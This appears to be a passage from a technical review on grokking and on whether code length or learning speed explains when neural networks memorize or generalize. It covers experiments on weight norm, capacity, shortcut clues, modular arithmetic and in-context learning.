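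These results suggest another explanation for why the unregularized networks in DeMoss and colleagues' comparison stayed complex and never generalized. Rounding errors, rather than a lack of pressure towards short codes, may have stopped them from learning. If so, weight decay would help mainly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue.

### The reply from the compression side

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because it depends on weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent by itself also favours efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but usually slower. DeMoss and colleagues argue that a small norm is only one way for a network to be simple, so a rising norm doesn't imply rising complexity. The L1 experiments of Notsawo and colleagues support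 this, because the networks generalized under a pressure towards simplicity while their ordinary norm grew. Notsawo and colleagues also found that adding layers to a linear network can make explicit penalties unnecessary, because gradient descent on deeper networks already favours solutions with few nonzero entries or low rank.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test. If any successful network must have been under some hidden pressure towards a short code, grokking can't count against the theory. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) is more cautious. It models grokking as a sharp shift in a trade-off between fit and complexity, and describes this as a hypothesis about transformers and "not a proof about SGD", the basic form of gradient training. Coarse-graining the networks that grok without regularization would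 be one way to test the reply. If their compressed size didn't fall, that would be evidence against the account, but a fall would not show that simplification caused the generalization.

### Separating cause from accompaniment

To test a supposed cause, an experiment has to change it directly and leave the rest of training alone. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) did this for the weight norm in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalized when their norm had fallen to about 54.5. The researchers then repeated the training, but once a network had memorized its training set, they rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

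| Norm, relative to free training | Median steps until generalization |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Networks generalized at all of these norms, so generalization doesn't require a falling norm. But over most of this range, each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the delay. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back. The norm's effect on the delay was also weak in a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales signals inside the network and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the output.

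A network with a fixed total norm can still lower its loss by moving norm from the memorizing circuit to the more efficient rule. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that networks generalize because their norm falls, but it is compatible with circuit efficiency, the idea that networks favour the circuit that makes better use of their norm.

Norm is also a poor early predictor of generalization. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned addition modulo 31 with the Adam optimizer. Every run with weight decay of up to 0.003 generalized, while runs without weight decay did not within 15,000 epochs. The study measured the part of the norm in directions that barely affect the outputs on the training data. By the end of training, this part was smaller in every group of networks that had generalized than in any group that had only memorized, but early in training no single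 threshold separated the two kinds of group.

The evidence against a causal role is stronger for rank. Limiting rank failed to speed up grokking in transformers, and when Mehendale and Chopra penalized the nuclear norm in a network with one hidden layer before it had generalized, the penalty delayed grokking. They also show that comparing a rank-limited network with an ordinary one can easily mislead. Writing a matrix as a product changes the speed of learning even without a rank limit, so the limit would have seemed to help in that comparison.

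The same one-hidden-layer network also grokked without weight decay, after about 12,700 steps. Its effective rank later fell by 15%, compared with 0.5% under strong weight decay. In this network, then, weight decay did not cause generalization, and it prevented most of the later fall in rank. The training loss was squared error, which penalizes logits that overshoot their targets, so scaling them up without limit would not have lowered the loss. This fits Prieto and colleagues' argument that weight decay matters most when the loss keeps falling as the logits grow.

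Norm, rank and output scale are easier to manipulate than code length. Holding one of them fixed still lets a network shorten its description in other ways, so these experiments can rule out one stand-in for code length but not every pressure towards short codes. Abudy and colleagues' evolutionary searches selected directly for fewer bits, but their populations already contained a network with the rule. A closer test of grokking would start from a network that has only memorized, penalize its code length directly, and check whether it generalizes sooner than a network under an equally strong penalty that ignores code length.

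## Predicting the amount of data at which a network switches

If the code lengths of two solutions cross at some amount of data, networks trained from scratch on less data than that should use one solution, and networks trained on more should use the other. This differs from grokking, which happens within a single training run on a fixed set of examples. Marty and colleagues tested the crossover prediction most directly, using images that give a network several ways to work out the label.

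### Shape, colour and watermarks

Each image shows a handwritten digit, and the network has to decide whether it is 5 or higher. The images come from two groups and contain three clues:

- The digit's shape determines the label, except that Marty and colleagues can flip a fraction of the labels to make shape less reliable.
- The digit is red or green. Red means 5 or higher in the first group, and green means 5 or higher in the second. If 75% of the images come from the first group, a network that uses only colour can be right 75% of the time.
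- The last column of pixels contains a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each group has its own bank of patterns. A network that has memorized the banks can therefore tell which group an image belongs to and what its colour means.

In the first experiment, 75% of the images came from one group, there were no watermarks and no labels were flipped. With ideal probabilities, colour left 0.81 bits per label unexplained and shape left none, but colour was much easier to learn. In the second experiment, the groups were the same size, so colour alone was useless. Flipping 15% of the labels left 0.61 bits per label unexplained by shape. Watermark and colour together determined every label, including the flipped ones, but using them required memorizing two banks of 50 patterns.

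Marty and colleagues predicted the switch in four steps:

1. For each clue, make a training set in which the other clues are shuffled among the images, so that only this clue predicts the label.
2. Train new networks on larger and larger parts of this set. The area between their learning curve and its final level is the model cost, as in other prequential estimates.
3. Measure the trained network's average loss on held-out images from the original mixture. This is the cost per label.
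4. For each number of training images N, add the model cost to N times the cost per label. The clue with the lowest total is the predicted one.

If two solutions have model costs L₁ and L₂ and costs per label ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, their totals are equal at

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

For example, suppose colour requires 50 bits plus 0.81 bits per label, and shape requires 850 bits plus 0.05 bits per label. Shape then has the lower total above 800/0.76, or about 1,050 images. The full calculation also includes partly trained networks, which take fewer bits to describe but predict less well.

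To find the actual switch, Marty and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the original images. They then shuffled one clue at a time among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The switch is the training-set size at which shuffling the new clue starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

### Predicted and observed switches

The predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 across experiments that varied the reliability of the clues and the size of the watermark banks. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee. Networks stopped using colour with less data when colour was less reliable, and stopped using shape with less data when more labels were flipped. They needed more data to switch to watermarks when the watermark banks were larger.

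The networks switched gradually, although the calculation predicted abrupt switches. Each candidate solution in the calculation uses a single type of clue, so the prediction jumps from one to the next. A real network can use part of the new clue while still relying on the old one, and Marty and colleagues suggest that such mixtures explain the gradual change.

In the second experiment, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they shifted to the memorized watermarks and became worse at recognizing digits. A network that depends on the watermarks would fail on images from a new source with unfamiliar patterns. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can act as regularization.

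### How independent is the prediction?

Marty and colleagues measured code length with the same type of network they used to test the predictions, a small one with two hidden layers. Their measure of code length also measures learning speed, so the prediction and the outcome are closely related.

The relation can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let ℓ(n) be the loss on new images after training on n images with one informative clue, and let A(m) be the sum of these losses for all sizes up to m. A network trained on m images has a model cost of A(m) − mℓ(m). With this network, the total for N labels is

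A(m) − mℓ(m) + Nℓ(m) = A(m) + (N − m)ℓ(m).

If the loss keeps falling with more data and is the same on the shuffled and original images, this total is smallest when m = N, where it equals A(N). The MDL prediction is therefore the clue with the lowest accumulated loss over all training sizes up to N.

A simpler rule would choose the clue with the lowest loss at N itself. Suppose that networks guess evenly about shape until they have 1,000 images and recognize it perfectly from then on, but learn colour almost immediately. The simpler rule predicts a switch to shape at 1,000 images. By then, shape has accumulated 1,000 bits of loss and colour only 810, so the MDL rule predicts a switch at about 1,230. If colour were right 98% of the time, it would accumulate only 0.14 bits per image, and the MDL prediction would move to about 7,100 images while the simpler one stayed at 1,000. Marty and colleagues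 compare the observed switches only with the MDL prediction, so their correlation doesn't show how much better accumulated loss predicts the switch than the learning curves alone.

The result also depends on measuring code length by learning speed. Bob already has the images, so a table for the watermarks needs only one bit per pattern to record its group, or 100 bits for both banks. A program that recognizes handwriting almost certainly takes more bits. Under a code suited to tables, the watermarks would therefore give a shorter code than shape at every dataset size, and the networks' reliance on shape at intermediate sizes would contradict the theory.

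The experiment shows that learning curves measured on each clue separately can predict which clue the network relies on when all of them are present. This is useful because the clues could have interfered with each other during training. But the experiment doesn't show that a network tends to learn the shorter solution under a code chosen without reference to the network.

### Running out of room

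Another way to predict a threshold is from the network's capacity. If a network can store only a limited number of bits, it has to do something other than memorize once its training data exceed that limit.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store by training transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The transformers had about 100,000 to 20 million weights and were trained for a million steps. The number of stored bits was the sequences' code length under uniform guessing minus their code length under the trained network. As the number of sequences grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

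Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. Both figures are lower limits, because a network trained with a better procedure might store more.

Morris and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary text, where a low loss can come from either memorized passages or general knowledge of the language. They separated the two by subtracting the bits that a reference network trained on much more text would also save. Loss on new text rose as the training set approached the network's capacity, then fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. This is an example of double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as the network, the dataset or the training time grows. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store examples separately has to share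 information between them, which leads to generalization.

They call the start of this improvement "grokking", but they are comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking usually means a delay within one training run.

The capacity threshold also differs from the crossover point in code length. For labels with log₂ V bits each, a network with P weights and a capacity of C bits per weight fills up at

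n = CP / log₂ V.

The crossover point, K / log₂ V, depends on the length of the rule rather than the network's capacity. Under a code that describes the rule directly, doubling the size of the network doubles the amount of data it can memorize but leaves the crossover point unchanged. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 197,000 weights in DeMoss and colleagues' addition network could hold about 709,000 bits, eight times as many as the complete addition table. The network still learned the rule, so it can't have done so because it ran out of room to memorize the table.

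Measured capacity also depends heavily on training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which networks stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Basareh and colleagues tuned the training settings and showed their networks each fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, up to 40,000 times. The smallest width that could memorize a set of random facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of weights rose much faster than the width, because the networks also had a table of weights for the names in the facts, and this table grew as facts were added.

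Networks of the same width could memorize more facts when some of the facts followed from others. For example, a network needs to store a relation only once if it holds in both directions. The number of examples a network can fit therefore depends on how the examples are related as well as on the network's size, even before it learns a complete rule.

### Memorization time against generalization time

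Song and Ye tested directly whether capacity determines when a network memorizes first. Half of the division table modulo 113 contains 6,328 pairs, and their networks output one of 115 symbols, the 113 numbers and two signs. Memorizing the labels therefore takes 6,328 × log₂ 115 ≈ 43,300 bits, or about 55,000 weights at the measured 0.785 bits per weight. Networks well above this size still generalized at once, and generalization was delayed only in even larger ones, so enough capacity to memorize the labels did not by itself make a network memorize first.

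Song and Ye explain this with two times they measured separately. The memorization time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on the same number of random labels. The generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division. They predicted that grokking would begin at the network size where memorization becomes faster than generalization.

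Even a network with ample capacity can take a very long time to memorize. The table below gives results for 6,328 random labels, with two runs at each size.

| Weights | Capacity relative to the labels | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | 1.8 times | More than 30,000 in both runs |
| 114,000 | 2.1 times | 10,400 and 11,700 |
| 146,000 | 2.6 times | 814 on average |
| 1,544,000 | 28 times | 17 on average |

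Song and Ye's fitted formula predicts that a network with 114,000 weights needs about 230 epochs to generalize on division. The network has twice the capacity it needs to memorize the division table, but it learns the rule long before it could have filled that capacity.

Across datasets, memorization time depended mostly on the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would occupy. Memorization took roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is that fraction, or about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and 190 when they fill a quarter. The number of bits therefore affects learning speed only relative to the size of the network.

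Song and Ye also ruled out a more direct link between bits and training time. A network of 100,000 weights with f = 0.275 has about 21,600 bits to store, so finding weights that fit by random guessing would take about 2^21,600 attempts. But in a version of the formula fitted to a narrower range of sizes, the labels lengthened training by a factor of only about 70. Gradient training doesn't search at random, so the rarity implied by a solution's code length can't be used to calculate how long training will take to find it.

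### Where grokking begins and ends

For each of ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, Song and Ye recorded the smallest network that reached high training accuracy before high test accuracy in all ten runs. The rank correlation between these sizes and the predicted sizes was 0.988. The predictions were typically about 48% too high, but they fitted the observed sizes better than capacity alone did.

The agreement is less impressive than the correlation makes it look. Generalization time and the delay come from the same record of test accuracy, so the prediction and the outcome are not independent. The definition of grokking is also very broad, since a one-epoch delay counts. For modulus 113, networks with about 138,000 to 155,000 weights grokked in every run by this definition, but their shortest delays were two or three epochs. A delay that short doesn't show that the network stored the whole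 table first.

The prediction also depends on how accuracy is scored. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout and test accuracy without it. When they also scored the random labels without dropout, memorization appeared 2 to 14 times as fast, which would move the predicted start of grokking towards smaller networks. In a separate test with different strengths of weight decay, they could locate both the predicted and the observed size in only 19 of 42 cases. There, the prediction added no detectable information beyond the modulus and the weight decay.

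When extended to larger prime moduli, the fitted formulas predict that no network should grok consistently beyond a prime near 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193. The number of labels to memorize grows roughly with the square of the modulus, so only a larger network can memorize them quickly, but a larger network also generalizes sooner. Beyond the limit, the formulas give a longer memorization time than generalization time at every network size.

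The prediction was roughly right. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but no network size they tried grokked in every run at 193, 197 or 199. At 197, networks again grokked consistently when trained on 40% of the pairs or fewer, which left less to memorize. However, when Song and Ye measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed, contrary to the formulas. The limit is therefore a trend in a few runs per size rather than a sharp boundary.

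Larger primes also make the lookup table longer, so the MDL account is consistent with memorization disappearing as the primes grow. But a 2,000-bit rule would be shorter than the table at every prime in the study, including those where the networks memorized first. The two learning times can therefore explain why the order changes near 168, but code length cannot.

### Memorizing is not filling in a table

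The lookup table in the MDL calculation has separate entries, but networks don't learn random labels independently. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image networks on random labels for between 3,125 and 50,000 photographs. If each label were learned on its own, the number of times a network had to see an image would not depend on how many others there were. Instead, it was roughly

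t = a + b/n,

where n is the number of images. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, a wide network needed to see each of 3,125 images about 59 times to reach 95% accuracy, but each of 50,000 images only about 36 times. The effect also occurred when the images were random pixels, so it doesn't require any resemblance between photographs.

Sixteen times as many labels took about ten times as many weight updates, and memorizing them fully required a wider network. The amount of training needed therefore increases with the number of bits to store, but not in proportion to it.

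Earlier training can further change the relation between the number of bits needed to send data and the time a network needs to store it. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), transformers trained to memorize random binary sequences needed fewer presentations to memorize new ones, and large networks could learn a sequence from a single presentation. The number of bits needed to send a new random sequence is the same before and after this practice.

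### When more examples speed up or slow down the rule

More data usually makes networks generalize sooner in modular arithmetic. Doubling the data made Kataria's two-hidden-layer networks generalize about four times as fast, but doubling their width made them only about 1.2 times as fast. Song and Ye's formula for transformers gives a speed-up of more than four times when the width doubles, so neither figure for width holds in general.

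Code length explains the direction of the data effect but not its size. For addition modulo 113, training on 60% of the pairs instead of 30% increases the number of bits that a 2,000-bit rule saves from about 24,100 to 50,300, a factor of 2.1. The MDL calculation does not show why this would change the time fourfold. The rule has the shorter code once the training set exceeds about 2% of the pairs, far below the smallest fraction that Kataria used.

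The delay also depends on settings that leave the data and the rule unchanged. Nearly all of Kataria's runs generalized with a weight decay of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the delay grew exponentially with weight norm, at the same rate for several moduli. Kataria asks whether an MDL argument could explain the weight decay boundary. Such an argument would have to relate code length to the strength of the training pressure, because changing the weight decay doesn't change the code length of either the table or the rule.

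In some tasks, more data eventually slows generalization. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), So, Lee and No trained small transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which compares two strings of letters by filling in a table of scores, each computed from three neighbouring scores. The networks learned to produce the whole 6 × 6 table for two five-letter strings. The researchers varied the training set from 200 to 100,000 examples and counted the weight updates needed to reach high test accuracy.

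The networks generalized in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size. This optimal size is different from the critical size, the smallest at which any run generalized within 50,000 updates. Comparing code lengths could at best predict the critical size. Above the critical size, more examples only increase how much the rule shortens the code, so code length does not explain why generalization took more updates when the dataset was larger than the optimal size. In three-digit multiplication, more data sped up generalization at first and then made little difference.

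To separate rule learning from memorization, So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of each table. A network could predict the table from the rule but had to memorize the four bits. It learned both at about the same pace when given few examples, but with many examples it learned the table before the much shorter random ending, which took longer to memorize as the dataset grew. Early in training, accuracy on training tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on new tables and accuracy on the random endings. This suggests that the networks were learning the rule and memorizing individual examples at the same time. Near the critical size, networks could even fit the training set faster when it had more examples, presumably because a partial rule already explained some of the answers.

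### Rules of equal length that are not equally easy

The same study compares code length with learning speed using elementary cellular automata. In these automata, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify any such rule. So and colleagues trained transformers to produce the next eight rows from a row of 20 cells.

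Storing one answer without the rule takes 20 × 8 = 160 bits. Under the eight-bit code, the rule is therefore shorter after a single example, and this is equally true of all 256 possible rules. The networks nevertheless treated three of them very differently:

- For Rule 110, generalization became faster with more data and then levelled off.
- For Rule 90, the networks generalized, but large datasets took longer than intermediate ones.
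- For Rule 150, the networks rarely generalized within the training budget.

So and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a network can predict from part of the input. Under Rule 110, a single neighbouring cell gives a slight hint about the next value. Rule 90 outputs 1 when exactly one of the two outer neighbours is 1, so either neighbour alone gives no information. Rule 150 outputs 1 when the number of 1s among all three cells is odd, so even two of them give no information.

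In a small random sample of Rule 90, a single neighbouring cell may by chance agree with the output slightly more often than not, and this imbalance shrinks as the sample grows. To test whether such imbalances help networks generalize, So and colleagues trained networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones among the 20 cells, which makes the imbalances larger. On large datasets, these networks needed substantially fewer updates to generalize to ordinary random rows. In another comparison, removing the single-cell imbalances from the first step of a 2,000-example dataset made the dataset slower to fit on average, although this also changed other properties of the inputs.

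A prequential code measured with these transformers would give Rule 150 a long description, because the transformers rarely learn it. The code would predict their failure, but only because that failure was already part of the measurement. The eight-bit code doesn't depend on the networks, but it gives the same length to the rule they learn easily and the one they hardly learn at all.

### What moves each threshold

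Changing the training settings is a practical way to tell whether a threshold comes from code length or learning speed. If the code is fixed in advance, a crossover point can move only when the data or the competing solutions change. The dataset size at which Song and Ye's networks start to memorize before learning the rule depends on the number of weights and shifts with weight decay, so it is not a code-length threshold. It depends on which of two learning processes is faster, and the number of bits to memorize matters because it slows one of them. The optimal dataset size in So and colleagues' work also reflects learning speed, while the threshold of Morris and colleagues reflects capacity.

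The switches that Marty and colleagues observed are the best candidates for switches determined by code length, since they moved as predicted when the reliability of a clue or the number of watermarks changed. But their measure of code length depends on how fast the networks learn, so a change in training settings could move the predicted and observed switches together. The critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues describe partly avoids this problem, since it hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, but their theory derives it from weight norm instead of bits. To isolate the effect of code length, an experiment would have to fix the code before training and then predict how much data networks that learn at different speeds need to switch.

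## Memorized tasks and general rules in in-context learning

In-context learning makes it easier to separate code length from learning speed, because researchers can write the competing solutions as short computer programs and measure the length of those programs instead of a network's. The networks in these experiments learn first during training, by updating their weights, and then from the examples in each input.

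Each level has its own claim about code length. The first is that ordinary training rewards networks for inferring simple predictors from the examples in a context. The second is that code length helps determine whether the weights come to store the training tasks or a general method that also works on new tasks. The first claim can be true of a network that stores its training tasks.

### The next-token loss as a prequential code

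Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, derive the first claim from the way sequence models train. A context is a series of examples z₁, …, zₙ. After reading the first t − 1 of them, the network holds a fitted model of the task in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its input. It uses this model to give a probability to the next example. Training minimizes the sum

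L(context) = −Σ log₂ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

Each term is the number of bits Alice needs to send the next example after she and Bob have both run the network on the earlier ones, so the sum is a prequential code length. Alice and Bob had to retrain a network for every block when sending image labels, but here a single pass through a fixed network fits the earlier examples.

When answers have the form ux + v modulo 113, as in the earlier example, a network that infers the hidden u and v from ten answers needs 13.64 bits, while one that only stores the ten answers needs 68.2. Both could reproduce those answers perfectly, so the rule gives a lower loss only on new answers. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training reduces the complexity of the fitted model along with its error.

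Bob also needs the network itself, but the training loss doesn't count the bits in its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues recognize that the weights could store one dataset, and they rely on training across many datasets to prevent this. That protection is limited, because storage can also help across many datasets. If u and v take only 100 pairs of values during training, storing those pairs roughly halves the bits per context, so next-token training rewards it.

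### Learning from short contexts

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the objective by training transformers that differed only in which input they had to label. One network predicted the label of a new input, as in ordinary training. The other reproduced the label of an input that had already appeared in the context, so it minimized error on past data alone. Both had to compress the context into 128 numbers before receiving the input to label, which prevented the second network from copying the label directly from the context. The tasks were linear functions, sums of three sine waves, and the game Mastermind, in which a player learns how many digits of each guess at a hidden code are right.

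On new tasks of all three kinds, the network trained on new inputs made smaller errors than the other network when the context was short. With long contexts, the two did equally well. The gap persisted to longer contexts on the harder tasks.

Part of this result is expected, because only one of the networks was trained to predict new labels. A variant in which the networks output polynomial coefficients gives more direct evidence about simplicity. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the network trained on past labels used high-degree terms to fit the noise, while the network trained on new labels stayed closer to the true curve.

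In another experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues counted the loss only on the second half of each sequence. Networks trained this way predicted worse from short contexts than networks trained on the whole sequence. The researchers attribute this to a weaker pressure towards simple models, but these networks had also not been trained to predict from short contexts. In longer contexts, which both kinds of network had been trained on, their performance did not differ significantly.

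The same experiments showed that the right objective doesn't guarantee a short code:

- Small networks trained from scratch on each dataset did worse than in-context learners when data were scarce, but they caught up with more data and overtook them on Mastermind. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that an in-context learner has to fit its data in one pass and hold the result in activations, which are far fewer than weights.
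- Only a transformer without the 128-number limit did well on Mastermind. On sequences with hidden changing states, two networks of a different design, called state-space models, did better than that transformer.
- GPT-4o, a 2024 language model told to reply to Mastermind questions with just two digits, did worse than a small network trained on the game. It also did worse than a baseline that always predicted the frequencies of the answers in the context.

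### Storing the urns or counting the balls

The second claim is about what the weights store. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, using a task about drawing balls from urns. There are D urns, where D is called the task diversity, and each urn holds m types of ball in its own random proportions. For each training sequence, the computer picks one urn and draws balls from it, putting each ball back before drawing the next. The network sees the balls drawn so far and predicts the next one.

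The memorizing predictor knows the proportions in all D urns. It works out how likely each urn is to have produced the balls so far, then averages the urns' proportions using these probabilities as weights. The generalizing predictor assumes that the urn could have any proportions. If nₖ of the first n balls are of type k, it gives the next ball a probability of

(nₖ + 1) / (n + m)

of being type k.

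Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After two red balls, the first urn is 16 times as likely as the second. The memorizing predictor then gives red a probability of 76%, and the generalizing predictor gives it 75%. After ten red balls, the generalizing predictor gives 92%, but the memorizing predictor gives only 80%, because no training urn has a higher share of red. On a new urn that is almost entirely red, the memorizing predictor would keep underestimating the probability of red.

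The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns. With eight types of ball and sequences of 128, the generalizing predictor needs about 13.3 bits more per sequence than someone who knows which urn it is, because it has to learn the proportions. The memorizing predictor only has to identify the urn, which takes at most log₂ D bits for D urns, so it uses at least 9.3 fewer bits per sequence than the generalizing predictor with 16 urns and at least 5.3 fewer with 256.

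Wurgaft and colleagues used two other tasks with the same structure. In linear regression, each task is a hidden list of numbers that turns inputs into noisy outputs. The memorizing predictor averages over the lists used in training, while the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which estimates a new list from the context. In classification, the network receives noisy items with labels and must label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor uses the item's label from training, regardless of the context, while the generalizing predictor copies the label of the most similar items in the context.

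### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two predictors as rival hypotheses and calculate how the odds between them should change with training. The derivation has four steps:

1. By Bayes's rule, the log-odds of the memorizing predictor equal its log-odds before training plus the logarithm of how much more probable it makes the training data.
2. Let L_M and L_G be the average losses of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. For a learner that made full use of N samples, the data would contribute N(L_G − L_M) to the log-odds.
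3. Networks make poorer use of their data. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that after n steps a network's loss is A/n^α above its final level. Adding up this excess over N steps gives an amount proportional to N^(1−α), so they replace N by an effective number of samples, γN^(1−α).
4. Networks are also assumed to favour simple solutions. A predictor with Kolmogorov complexity K gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β adjusts how strongly complexity counts.

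Together these give the log-odds

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) [L_G(D) − L_M(D)] − ln 2 · [K_M(D)^β − K_G^β].

The first term grows with training and favours the memorizing predictor, while the second is a fixed penalty for that predictor's greater complexity. The network's prediction should be a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing one. At η = 0 the weights are equal, and at η = 3 the memorizing predictor has 95% of the weight.

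The effective number of samples is the least rigorous part of the derivation. A larger α means the network's loss falls faster, but it also makes N^(1−α) smaller, so a faster learner would count as getting less from its data. The derivation also makes γ depend on a predictor's own loss, so γ should differ between the two predictors, but the formula uses a single value. In practice, α and γ are fitted values that describe how quickly evidence builds up in a particular set of networks.

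### Estimating complexity and fitting the networks

To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program and removed comments and unnecessary spaces. They added any data the program needed, such as the table of urn proportions, and stored each number as its difference from the previous one. They then compressed the code and data with four standard compression tools and kept the smallest result. The estimate leaves out the software library that both predictors use. They caution that a transformer may find some of the library's operations easier to carry out than others.

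Random proportions have no pattern, so they can't be compressed, and the memorizing predictor's K grows roughly in proportion to D. The generalizing predictor's K stays the same because it doesn't need a table.

For each experimental setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks, with D between 4 and 4,096, and recorded their predictions throughout training to map behaviour at each combination of N and D. They chose α, β and γ to match the networks' predictions on 80% of the combinations and kept the other 20% for testing. They made 72 maps, varying the task, the context length, the number of dimensions and the network width.

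| Task | Agreement with the networks' predictions | Correlation between predicted and observed weight on memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Mean rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | Mean R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Mean agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

An earlier method fitted a separate weight for every combination of N and D, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of these maps. Three parameters were enough here, and all were necessary. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far more than the networks did, and without α, it predicted that memorization would happen much too fast.

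The measure of complexity failed in three of the classification settings. With few items to remember, the networks memorized, but the programs for the memorizing and generalizing predictors had about the same compressed size and nearly the same loss, so the formula did not favour memorization. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five in these settings, which restored a good fit. Copying a label from the context is apparently harder for a transformer than the short Python program suggests. They made this correction after seeing how the networks behaved, so these settings don't support the idea that program length predicts what networks learn.

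The formula also doesn't cover the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues applied it only after some mixture of the two came close to the network's predictions.

### From memorized tasks to the rule, and back

The formula accounts for two switches in opposite directions. For a fixed amount of training, networks switch from using memorized tasks to using the rule as D increases. A larger D raises the complexity penalty and reduces the loss advantage of memorizing, so networks need more training before the evidence for memorizing outweighs the penalty.

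At moderate D, networks first follow the rule and later return to the tasks they have seen. Every new sequence adds to the evidence for the memorizing predictor, but the penalty doesn't change. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N*(D) = { ln 2 · [K_M(D)^β − K_G^β] / (γ[L_G(D) − L_M(D)]) }^(1/(1−α)).

This formula adds two adjustable powers and a scale factor to the crossover point for repeated samples. The crossover resembles the change from digit shapes to memorized watermarks in Marty and colleagues' images. As D grows, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so N* increases faster than in proportion to D. If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time.

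At moderate task diversity, limited capacity can't explain why the rule appears early, because the same network later memorizes the tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest this explanation for networks trained on many tasks, which may learn a broader solution because they lack the capacity to encode all of them.

In the urn task, observed switching times followed the predicted curve except at the two largest values of D, 256 and 512, where the networks switched later than predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had to extend training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512 to see these switches. They also lowered the learning rate gradually, because networks trained at a constant rate often levelled off before they had fully adopted the memorizing predictor. In linear regression, gradually lowering the rate worked when it had first taken 500 steps to reach its peak, but not when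 it had taken 5,000.

Wurgaft and colleagues use the slow return to dispute a conclusion by Raventós and colleagues, who found that above some task diversity, networks kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this too, but the networks were also getting closer to the memorizing predictor, and faster. They expect such networks to switch to memorizing eventually, perhaps after a very long time.

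### Is the complexity penalty a code length?

A real code would determine α, β and γ without any fitting. Every bit saved on the data would offset exactly one bit of the model, so α would be 0 and β would be 1. If the losses are averages per ball, γ would be the number of balls predicted at each step. Wurgaft and colleagues used 64 sequences per step in the urn task, so γ would be 8,192 with sequences of 128 balls.

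The literal calculation puts the switch far too early. Suppose Alice stores each of an urn's eight proportions in 32 bits, or 256 bits per urn, and ignores the small difference between the two programs. The table below shows when the lookup table would save as many bits as it takes to store.

| Urns | Table, bits | Bits saved per sequence, at least | Training steps to crossover, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
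| 16 | 4,100 | 9.3 | 7 |
| 64 | 16,400 | 7.3 | 35 |
| 256 | 65,500 | 5.3 | 193 |
| 512 | 131,000 | 4.3 | 476 |

Storing the proportions twice as precisely would double these times, but they would still be tiny compared with the networks' millions of training steps. The literal code predicts that the switching time grows faster than D, so explaining that pattern alone doesn't require α. But a network that minimized total code length would memorize 256 urns almost at once.

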